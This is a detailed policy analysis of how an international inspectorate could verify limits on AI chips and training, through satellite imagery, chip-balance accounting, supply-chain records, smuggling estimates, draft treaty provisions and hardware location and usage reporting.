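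The estimate below assumes that China now has 1,000 large data centres that public sources mention, and that software can narrow all other buildings down to 10,000 candidates. Nobody has yet built software that can do this reliably. The estimate also assumes that an analyst works 200 eight-hour days a year and that a sharp image costs $1,000, which is within the Federation of American Scientists' range of hundreds to several thousand dollars.

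| Task | Assumed effort | Images bought | Analyst-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey: measure 1,000 known sites | Two images and three days each | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| First survey: sort 10,000 candidates | 15 minutes each, free images only | 0 | 310 |
| First survey: check the 5% that remain doubtful | One image and one day each | 500 | 500 |
| Each year: watch 100 priority sites monthly | Half a day for each image | 1,200 | 600 |
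| Each year: recheck the other 900 sites | One image and half a day each | 900 | 450 |
| Each year: sort 1,000 new candidates and check 5% | As in the first survey | 50 | 80 |

The first survey would need 19 analysts for a year and about 2,500 images, which would cost $2.5 million. That is nearly as many images as the IAEA acquired worldwide in 2025. Monitoring would then take six analysts and about 2,150 images a year. Two images per site is a small allowance, as Epoch AI lists seven high-resolution images for Horinger.

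The number of candidate buildings matters most. If the software left 100,000 buildings to sort instead of 10,000, and 5% were again doubtful, the survey would need 7,000 images and about 56 analysts. Monthly monitoring is too slow to catch a truck removing chips, but it would work well for construction, which takes many months.

### What inspectors would have to enter to learn

An inspectorate could discover a large, conventionally cooled, undeclared data centre without a tip if it searched widely and governments did not restrict the images. It could also date the construction, judge whether the site was running and estimate its power. This would be enough to expose a large misstatement. If a state declared 100 megawatts and the inspectorate estimated 250 from the equipment, the true figure would probably be at least 179. An estimate of 130 would justify a question but not an accusation,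 because the true figure could easily be 93.

Someone would have to go inside to count the chips, identify their type or see which racks were empty. Images also cannot show whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions, though an agreement might forbid only the training. It may also be unclear who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates the power of a Chinese site at 221 megawatts but says only that the chips there "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

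Satellite images would be of little use for finding a small site inside a factory until the inspectorate had a lead. With an address, an analyst could compare the building with older pictures and look for changes such as a new power line or extra cooling. A lack of changes would not clear the factory, because its existing equipment might have had enough spare capacity for 5,000 chips.

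## Counting AI chips through the supply chain

A state could put 5,000 AI chips in a hall beside a smelter, and satellite analysts would probably never notice. Satellite detection will also get harder, because a hidden site of a given capability will need less power over time. Chips perform about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. An inspectorate could instead estimate how many chips the state should have and compare that with the number its inspectors find. A shortfall would justify a search, although it would not identify the building.

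### A balance for chips

The IAEA already does this kind of accounting for nuclear material. Inspectors take the amount a plant held at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. The agency calls the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero even when no material has been diverted, because scales are imperfect and some material sticks to the pipes. The agency therefore has to judge whether the difference is too large for measurement error to explain.

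The same sum for a state's chips would be:

- expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements
- gap = expected stock − chips verified at declared sites

Retirements are chips that have failed or that their owners have scrapped. The figures below are invented.

| | Chips | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,400,000 | 12,000 |
| Plus production and imports | 900,000 | 12,000 |
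| Minus exports | 100,000 | 4,000 |
| Minus retirements | 200,000 | 8,000 |
| Expected stock | 2,000,000 | |
| Verified at declared sites | 1,960,000 | 5,000 |
| Gap | 40,000 | about 20,000 |

The standard error is the typical size of the mistake in a figure. Independent mistakes partly cancel out, so the inspectorate squares the five standard errors, adds them and takes the square root. The total is about 19,800 chips, or 1% of the expected stock. The largest errors dominate this total. Perfect export records would reduce it only to 19,400, so the inspectorate would do better to improve its count of the opening stock.

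### What a 1% error can hide

If the inspectorate accepts a 5% risk of accusing a state that has hidden nothing, and errors in the count follow a normal distribution, it should raise an alarm when the gap exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or about 33,000 chips. The gap of 40,000 in the example would trigger an alarm. But a state that hid exactly 33,000 chips would escape detection half the time, because errors are as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. The chance of detection reaches 95% only when the hidden stock is twice as large, about 66,000 chips.

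The next table converts hidden stocks into electrical power, at 1.2 kilowatts for each H100 and 2.1 for each B200.

| Hidden chips | Chance of an alarm | Power if H100s | Power if B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8% | 6 MW | 10 MW |
| 20,000 | 26% | 24 MW | 42 MW |
| 33,000 | 50% | 40 MW | 69 MW |
| 66,000 | 95% | 80 MW | 138 MW |

A single 138-megawatt site would be a reasonable target for satellite analysts. If the state split the same chips among 13 small sites, the analysts would probably miss them, but the balance would still show that chips were missing. Both methods would most likely miss a single 6-megawatt site. To detect 5,000 missing chips 95% of the time, the inspectorate would have to reduce its standard error to about 1,500 chips, less than 0.08% of the stock.

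Inspectors could conceivably count chips this precisely, though not uranium powder, because chips are separate objects with serial numbers. They could check a random sample of the serial numbers instead of reading them all. If 1% of the entries in a site's register were false, a random sample of 299 would include at least one false entry 95% of the time. Inspectors would have to visit sites at the same time, or seal the racks, so that nobody could move chips between sites to have them counted twice.

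The inspectorate can also divide the total into smaller balances, as the IAEA does within nuclear plants. With the same 1% error, a company that owned 136,000 chips would trigger an alarm if about 2,200 were missing. But more balances produce more false alarms. An inspectorate that ran 100 a year would expect five from honest companies.

The arithmetic assumes random errors, but the most important errors are systematic. A customs office that overlooks a smuggling route will overlook it every month. If a state secretly imports 100,000 chips and hides them all, they are missing from both its expected stock and its declared sites, so its gap stays at zero. The gap appears instead in the accounts of the country the chips left. An inspectorate therefore has to balance the accounts of every country that handles chips, including countries that nobody suspects of seeking them.

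### Production, seen from outside

Nobody outside the industry has a full count of the AI chips that companies have made. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how Epoch AI estimates the number. For Nvidia, Epoch takes the company's reported quarterly revenue, splits it among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, and divides each model's share by an estimated price.

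Nvidia's chief executive later gave figures against which the model can be tested. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped, outside China, 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. The model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These are good estimates from public data, but the Blackwell one is 15% too low. If an inspectorate's standard error were 15% instead of 1%, nearly half a million of a state's two million chips could go missing without triggering an alarm.

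Estimates for other companies are rougher. Google does not disclose how many of its own chips it buys, so You and colleagues start from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and estimate what each chip costs to make. They put the price of one recent model at $12,000, while a research firm put it at $8,000. The lower price would imply 50% more chips for the same revenue. They put the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at 2 to 3 million, mainly because two large data centres hold about 1.3 million, probably around half the total.

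Simple mistakes can also distort a count. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract one company's chips from a residual category, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The error had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, a unit that lets analysts add up different chip models.

Any count of AI chips goes out of date because shipments are growing rapidly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. At that shipping rate, a one-month delay in the records would leave about 270,000 chips unaccounted for.

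An inspectorate could check chip production against the supply of parts. Modern AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that a packaging plant joins to the processor. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* converts numbers of chips into the memory, packaging capacity and silicon wafers they require. An inspectorate could do the reverse and calculate how many chips the delivered memory could supply. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a million of them need 80 million gigabytes. If memory makers had delivered 88 million for that model, the surplus would be enough for 100,000 more chips. Some of it might be in storage or in faulty units, but the packaging plant would have to account for it. The check is valuable because different companies, often in different countries, make the memory and the processor.

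### Chips that cross borders

Customs data help to show where chips went. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used them to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. But customs offices have no separate code for AI chips, so OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) has to use a code for processors and controllers in general, which covered $304 billion of imports in 2023, and another for servers and related machines.

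Comparing two countries' records of the same trade, as the IAEA's trade analysts do, reveals more. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $40,000 per chip, which is between the per-chip prices of H100 servers and newer ones, the $3.2 billion gap would amount to 80,000 chips. Epoch AI calls the pattern "consistent with" smuggling, and this caution is appropriate because the figures don't show what was inside the servers.

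Chinese customs offices recorded goods that smugglers were trying to hide. The export controls are American, and selling the chips is legal in China, so an importer had little reason to lie to Chinese officials. Under an agreement that bound China, however, the Chinese government could falsify or withhold these records if it wanted to hide chips. The exporting country's figures would then matter more, but in this case those figures were incomplete.

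Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling. It combines two methods to estimate that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One method starts with the chip diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in servers, although the indictment explicitly claims only that $510 million worth reached China. Epoch AI discounts such allegations for error, then scales them up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion, is that investigators detect a quarter of the total, but it allows for anything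 from 10% to 80%. This method gives an estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other method starts with the market inside China. Analysts multiply the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, which they put at between 204 and 12,000. They then add an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, which brings the total to about 700,000 chips.

Other researchers' figures overlap with these. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS (2025) called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Its overall estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips. The project that includes ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk built its estimate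 on CNAS's, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method for the Chinese market, so the overlap does little to corroborate the figures.

One case in Epoch AI's list resembles the balance an inspectorate would run. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 across its sites. The other 50,000 or so may have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI allows that none may have reached China. C4ADS (2026), which traced chips through six months of government records, says that Megaspeed's complex ownership may have ties to China. Nvidia could count the chips at Megaspeed's sites because it was the supplier and had access to them. An outsider with only trade records would have known how many chips were imported but not how many were at the sites.

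### Who holds the records

Outsiders can estimate the output of a large listed company to within perhaps 15%, but the high end of their range for smuggled chips is more than five times the low end. Data on China's own systems are weaker still. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats them as lower bounds because their coverage is limited and the country is opaque, and it leaves China out of its chart of planned growth. Much better records exist, but an inspectorate could obtain only some of them without legal powers.

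| Subject | Public | For sale | Held only by firms or governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Revenue and company statements | Analysts' estimates | Factory output and serial numbers |
| Memory and packaging | Memory in each chip model | Market research | Deliveries to each customer |
| Sales | Total revenue | Records of some shipments | Invoices and checks on buyers |
| Trade | National totals | Shipment records for some countries | Full customs declarations and export licences |
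| Retirements | Rough lifespans | Surveys of the second-hand market | Data centres' equipment registers |
| Use | Announced deals | Analysts' estimates | Rental companies' customer records |

Retirements are the weakest entry. You et al. assume that a chip lasts between three and six years, but do not model retirements. If a country's stock held steady at two million chips, it would retire between 330,000 and 670,000 a year. A state could report 50,000 working chips as scrap, and nobody relying on public data could contradict it.

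### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the fullest published proposal for compulsory chip records. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, somewhat fewer than it took to train several leading models of 2025. To enforce the ban, it would require states to report every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

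Within 120 days, each state would submit a register of these groups, listing the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, it would give 14 days' notice, wait for approval, and let inspectors watch the move. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had overseen their destruction, so that a state couldn't hide chips by calling them scrap.

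Under the draft, monitoring would begin when a plant makes the processor or its memory, and continue through packaging, testing, assembly and sale until the chips are installed at a declared site. A plant that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but sales to anyone else would be refused by default.

These duties would supply most of the figures in the chip balance. But even a 1% error in the balance would be much larger than the draft can tolerate. Under the draft's assumptions, 5,000 H100s could reach the training limit in a little over two days. The draft therefore adds inspections, interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence to the accounts. It says inspectors could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. It lists sites with 1,000 as uncertain and says groups of under 100 may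 be very difficult to find. Its deadlines don't consistently allow for this difficulty. The treaty text requires states to register every group above the limit within 120 days, but an appendix table allows two years for the smallest.

Chips held legally in groups below the limit would also be missing from the declared sites. States would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales that might be combined into larger groups. If 2% of a country's two million chips were in small offices and laboratories, the declared sites would be 40,000 chips short, enough to set off the alarm. The inspectorate would have to either register those chips too or subtract an estimate of them and accept a larger error.

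The most serious weakness is that national authorities would get all the sales records, while the draft agreement suggests that international inspectors could check limited samples. A sample can expose a false invoice, but an inspectorate needs the totals to calculate a balance. The new body would also have limited independence, because the United States and China would initially make up its governing council and each could veto the technical staff's decisions. The council would approve inspections of suspected sites, and its "proactive" decisions would require consensus. If the consensus rule covers inspections, either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

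### Chips older than the agreement

The opening stock of chips is hard to establish because nobody had to keep records for an inspectorate when the chips were sold. Any error would carry over into every later balance. Inspectors could check North Korea's first declaration against its plutonium and waste, but a chip has no comparable physical trace of its history.

The draft argues that the danger from hidden chips depends on how many there are, not on their share of the world's total. Some argue instead that old chips will soon cease to matter. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a stock hidden today would be a small share of the total within a few years. The draft's argument is stronger if an agreement limits training to a fixed size, because 5,000 old H100s can still break the limit. If the agreement also restricts new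 production, old chips will matter for longer. They eventually wear out, though, and a state that cannot openly buy spare parts may lose them sooner.

The draft calls for a few years of sales records, which may not be enough. Chips can last six years, so an inspectorate should ask for at least six years of records. Some of the sellers from that period will have closed, and some of the buyers will have been shell companies.

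### Chips made at home

Records from Nvidia and TSMC don't cover chips that a state makes in its own factories, of which Huawei's are the main example. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei made about 805,000 AI chips, the investment firm Bernstein about 700,000, and the US Commerce Department 200,000. You et al. suspect that the department counted only chips with entirely Chinese parts. The highest and lowest estimates differ by 605,000 chips, about nine times the smallest gap that an inspectorate could reliably detect with the balance in the example.

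Huawei has relied on foreign memory and on processors made by TSMC, so for now an inspectorate can use foreign suppliers' records to put some limit on its estimate of Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Once China can make enough memory itself, an inspectorate will need records from Chinese plants and inspectors in those plants to check them.

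A secret chip factory would be harder to hide than a secret data centre, because it needs specialised machines from a few suppliers. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. But Chinese factories already make AI chips without those machines, so an inspectorate would have to track older equipment as well.

### Resale and rental

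A buyer can pass every check and then resell the chips. In one of Epoch AI's cases, a broker arranged a $120 million order, large enough that Nvidia sent staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Such a visit cannot show where the servers will be a year later. In March, Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship". The draft's rule requiring notice before transfers would extend this monitoring to every later move, and the chips themselves might one day be able to confirm their location. Until then, inspectors would have to return and read serial numbers.

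Rental is different because the chips stay where they should be. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres and take the models home. Malaysia said it was checking the report. If every chip was still in its rack, neither country's balance would show a gap, even though a Chinese company had used the computing power.

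Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. Under current American rules, Chinese customers may generally rent chips abroad. An agreement that limited each country's computing power would therefore need records of customers as well as chips. ChinaTalk argues for a "know your customer" scheme like the one banks follow, in which rental companies establish who is really paying. A developer could still rent from five companies under five names, so the inspectorate would have to receive all the companies' records and look for customers with the same owner.

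### Duties that would replace tips

Much of what an intelligence service might tell an inspectorate about chips already exists in company files. An agreement could require the companies to send it directly, with copies to their governments:

- Chip makers would report the serial number, model and first buyer of every chip. Memory makers and packaging plants would separately report deliveries and faulty units.
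- Sellers and buyers would each report every resale, and customs offices would hand over records of individual shipments instead of national totals.
- Data centre owners would report what they hold, and would keep failed chips until an inspector had seen them destroyed.
- Rental companies would report the real identity of any customer who used more than an agreed amount of computing power.
- Makers of chips and chip-making machines would report suspicious enquiries and the orders they refused.

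The reports are most useful when two companies with different interests describe the same event. A Korean memory maker has little reason to help a Chinese packaging plant hide 100,000 chips, and a false invoice in Singapore would have to match the manufacturer's list in the United States to go unnoticed. A government could still order a company under its control to lie, so the inspectorate would need the right to examine both companies' original files.

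These duties would replace tips about purchases, shipments and middlemen. The inspectorate would still need tips to learn of a factory that never reported anything, or to get the address of missing chips. But if it knew that 40,000 chips had left a particular distributor and never reached their declared destination, it could ask the governments concerned a precise question and judge whether a tip matched the missing chips.

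The agreement would have to include the duties from the start, because states may not accept them later. The IAEA ran into this problem when it asked states to report nuclear exports, even though the reports were voluntary.

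## Reports sent by the hardware itself

If an owner resells or moves chips between inspections, an inspectorate could lose track of them unless the hardware itself sends reports. In hardware-based reporting, chips or devices installed in data centres produce signed records of location, identity or use. Nvidia already collects a limited version of these records from some customers, but most other forms of hardware-based reporting have only been proposed.

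### What a chip could report

A chip that sends reports holds a private key, a secret number it uses to calculate a signature for each record. The inspectorate uses the matching public key to confirm that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the record since. But a signature does not make a measurement accurate, and each kind of record leaves something out.

| Report | Measurement | Who signs | How the inspectorate checks it | What stays unknown |
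|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The chip's reply to a random challenge | The chip, with a key its maker installed | Compares the key with the maker's list | Where the chip is, and whether somebody has copied the key |
| Approximate location | The time the reply takes | The chip signs the reply, and the inspectorate's server signs the time | Converts the time into a maximum distance | The building, and what the chip is doing |
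| Running time | Hours of work or number of operations | The chip or a device beside it | Compares the total with a power meter | The purpose of the work |
| Network traffic | Amount and timing of data sent between chips | A device on the cable, called a network tap | Compares the traffic with what the declared work should produce | Work that never crosses that cable |
| Kind of work | Fingerprints of the program and snapshots of the model | The chip or a secure processor beside it | Reruns parts of the work on a trusted computer | Work that nobody logged, and often whether the model is dangerous |

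Network traffic can help distinguish training from ordinary use. In training, groups of chips repeatedly exchange corrections to the whole model. If a model has 100 billion internal numbers of two bytes each, a full exchange is 200 gigabytes, while a chatbot's answer may be a few kilobytes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using this difference to restrict chips as well as monitor them. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. Sending 200 gigabytes at 100 megabits a second would take nearly four and a half hours, so the group could answer questions but not efficiently join a larger training run. Training methods that exchange less data would weaken this limit.

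Some technology that could provide evidence about the kind of work chips are doing is already on sale. Nvidia's chips offer Confidential Computing, which could let two governments agree on a program and run it without either seeing the other's secret data. *Mechanisms* warns that existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand attacks by a well-funded state.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

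The inspectorate's server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is new each time. Engineers call this ping-based location verification, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster. The calculation is therefore:

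- maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, which reduces the limit to 1,000 kilometres. A cautious inspectorate would use the larger figure unless it knew the signal's route, because a radio link carries signals at almost the full speed of light.

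Real cables take detours, network equipment needs time to forward a message, and the chip needs time to sign it. Each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the limit. An owner could deliberately delay the reply but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. A quick reply therefore shows that the chip's key is nearby, but a slow one reveals very little about where the key is.

The required reply time depends on the distance to the nearest forbidden place. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be on the mainland. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so to show that a chip there was not in China, the inspectorate would need a server in the city and a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds.

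Several servers can narrow the area. Suppose two servers stand 1,200 kilometres apart, and the replies place the chip within 600 kilometres of one and 900 kilometres of the other. The chip must be in the lens-shaped overlap of the two circles, which is 300 kilometres across at its widest and about 870 kilometres long. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That would usually be enough to identify the country but not the building.

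*Mechanisms* identifies theft of the private key as the main security problem. With a copy of the key, another machine could reply from an approved city while the real chip ran elsewhere. The owner could also disconnect the chip, and the server could not tell whether a chip that didn't answer was hidden, broken or still in its box. Even so, if the 50,000 or so chips missing from Megaspeed's sites had been built to answer, Nvidia could have learned which were running on a network and roughly where.

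### Checking a usage record against a power meter

A chip's location does not reveal whether it is training a forbidden model. To check this, Baker and colleagues propose comparing what a data centre declares with measurements from separate sensors, such as power meters. The example below uses invented figures.

A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available over 30 days. At regular intervals, each chip signs a record of how long it has worked and a fingerprint of the program it ran. Over the month, the records add up to 4 million busy hours and 3.2 million idle ones. If a chip and its share of the server draw 1.2 kilowatts when busy and 0.4 when idle, the data centre should have used 6.08 million kilowatt-hours.

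The inspectorate's own sealed meter shows 6.88 million kilowatt-hours. Each hour that a chip worked while its record showed it as idle would add 0.8 kilowatt-hours, so the excess could represent 1 million undeclared chip-hours. That would be enough for at least three training runs at the limit in the draft agreement of November 2025, each taking roughly 250,000 chip-hours.

The comparison is only as accurate as the power estimate. An error of 5% in the expected total equals 380,000 chip-hours, enough to hide one such run. Busy chips also draw different amounts of power for different programs, and the owner may blame an excess on badly written code. Baker and colleagues list better predictions of a program's power use among the unsolved research problems.

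The meter also cannot detect when an owner declares every hour but lies about the work. The inspectorate would need to choose parts of the declared work at random and rerun them on a trusted computer. If 5% of the declared hours had false descriptions, a random sample of 59 hours would include at least one 95% of the time. The inspectorate would still have to recognise the false description from the rerun, which is not simple because the same program can give slightly different results on two runs, and a state could design data or code to pass the test.

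Finally, the inspectorate adds up the hours it could not verify. If there are too few for a forbidden training run, the data centre passes. *Mechanisms* calls this compute accounting. The inspectorate would have to combine the unverified hours from all of a state's data centres, because the state might split a run across several small ones.

### Two plans from July 2025

Baker and colleagues combine these methods with human sources in a six-layer scheme. The American research organisation RAND published it as a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The scheme covers projects that use thousands of chips for months. Each layer, if fully built, is meant to verify compliance by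 itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to hide a violation.

The human layers need little new technology, although nobody knows how well they would work against a government whose staff were loyal or afraid. Some chip security features are already common. Engineers could attach some taps and sensors to chips already in use, whereas chips with poor built-in security might need replacing. But according to the paper, states could probably get around all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The paper's list of unfinished work includes suitable taps, tamper-proof server enclosures and computing clusters that rival states could both secure.

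The six layers are also not fully independent. Taps and sensors would both send data to trusted clusters for analysis, so a compromised cluster could undermine two layers at once.

Harack and colleagues, in the Oxford report of the same month, rate whole agreements instead of devices. They think states could already verify many agreements to pool resources and, with some political limits, agreements to share knowledge or chips. On whether states can verify rules about what data centres compute, they answer "no" today and "yes" after five years of serious effort. For a system to detect AI emergencies, the answer goes from "no" to "maybe". They expect detailed rules for AI weapons to remain difficult to verify even after five years. These ratings rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little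 loss of efficiency.

Both plans conclude that existing hardware can help states cooperate on AI but cannot yet show that a determined state is obeying a limit on training. *Mechanisms* was more hopeful about one device, a secure processor that sits beside a chip and checks its work. In November 2024, the paper estimated that engineers could design and test a version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

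### American law and Nvidia's software in December 2026

Delay-based location software is already in use. In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for customers to monitor their chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), a small program on the customer's servers collects data on the chips' health, integrity and inventory, and the system combines these data with signal delays to estimate where the chips are. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a wider compliance programme that will require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool.

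Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, a substantial trial but only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in Epoch AI's count. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that the location data are meant to support audits by the US Commerce Department. The data would give Washington information about chips abroad, but would give other governments none about chips in the United States.

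Congress has not yet made location checks compulsory. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that on 1 December negotiators were still considering whether to include parts of it in the annual defence bill. Two days later, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) also described the tracking proposal as under consideration, and quoted an advocate of AI safety rules who saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

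The committee's text is looser than the location-verification law that the bill's supporters describe. Exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment, and the Commerce Department could choose among several kinds, including periodic inspections. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the text does not require companies to add tracking technology or remote shutdown, and that it lets the department waive some rules. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out a problem that safeguards inspectors would recognise: "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrived.

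The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that rough location checks are impossible, but it does not establish whether they would withstand an attack by a state.

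Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before operating. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) contrasts this with the current bill, which could reveal where a chip is but not disable it. A licence check would give whoever controlled the licences the power to switch off another country's data centres. An inspectorate needs only evidence, and this power would give states a reason to refuse the whole system.

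Opponents also argue that tracking will drive buyers elsewhere. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, says that strict American export rules of 1998 encouraged foreign companies to build satellites without American parts. It also says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. If only American chips report their location, buyers with something to hide will prefer other chips. An international agreement could avoid this by binding every manufacturer, but the inspectorate would then have to trust Huawei's records as well as Nvidia's.

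### Trusting the manufacturer

Nvidia designs its chips and writes the software that locates them. In a reporting system built on those chips, it would probably also install the keys that sign the records. An employee or a government with enough control over the company might then be able to sign false records, or use a software update to change what the chips measure. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip reporting. The US government might also ask Nvidia to stop sending data, as it asked satellite companies to withhold images in 2026.

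Nvidia also has commercial interests, which give it a reason to prefer a low count of diverted chips. In October 2026, it called the known diversion of American chips "insignificant", according to Infobae. In December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, accepted in closed testimony that some chips had reached China, according to a congressman cited in The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The two statements are compatible. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) cites a congressional summary of testimony that Nvidia also gave the US government Chinese customers' edits to planned sale conditions. None of this suggests that Nvidia would forge a location record, but a government that dislikes a finding could cite it against the company behind that finding.

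An inspectorate could not easily escape US control by finding a supplier elsewhere, because the US government can hold up even chips that foreign companies design and make. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that, under a US rule in force since 19 November 2026, factories anywhere need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. Designers based in many countries, including Israel, cannot qualify as authorized.

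This dependence is worse than relying on tips in one respect. A tip usually comes from the accused state's rival, which wants to expose a violation. A signed record from a chip in China may depend on Huawei, and one from a chip in the United States on Nvidia, so each company would be vouching for its own country. However, chips in every country could report continuously and in the same format, and a manufacturer would have to interfere with the system to hide a friendly state's violation. Inspectors can also take a chip apart to examine it.

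Publishing the design of the security components would let experts from rival states search for flaws. Baker and colleagues want open designs for the parts that control start-up, protect data and resist tampering. Chipmakers would have to adopt these designs, and might object to revealing neighbouring parts of the chip. A published design also doesn't show whether the factory followed it.

To check that chips were made as designed, inspectors from several states could choose finished chips at random, scan their circuits and compare them with the design. According to Baker and colleagues, a reliable method for this comparison still requires research. Sampling would also be expensive. If 5,000 chips in a stock of 2 million had a hidden alteration, inspectors would need to examine about 1,200 to have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If the examination destroyed the chips,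 and each was worth $40,000, it would cost $48 million, roughly a third of the IAEA's annual safeguards budget in the pandemic year.

Separate devices look more promising, because a power meter or network tap is much simpler than an AI chip and cheaper to take apart. The inspectorate could buy them from companies that have no part in making the chips, and both sides could examine samples before installation. If an American-made meter and a Chinese-made meter on the same power cable gave the same reading, neither government could easily blame the other's manufacturer. But the strongest kind of tap would need redesigned hardware around the chip, so the chipmaker would still have to cooperate. States would also want proof that the device could not leak their models, which is part of the wider question of who may see the data.

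Requiring signatures from several parties would make forgery harder. The system could reject any record not signed by, for example, both the manufacturer and the inspectorate. Their keys should be kept in separate chips, because whoever made a shared chip might be able to copy both. Requiring signatures from any two of three parties would prevent one party from blocking every report by refusing to sign. Multiple signatures would not help if the sensor's reading is wrong, because every party would sign the same false number.

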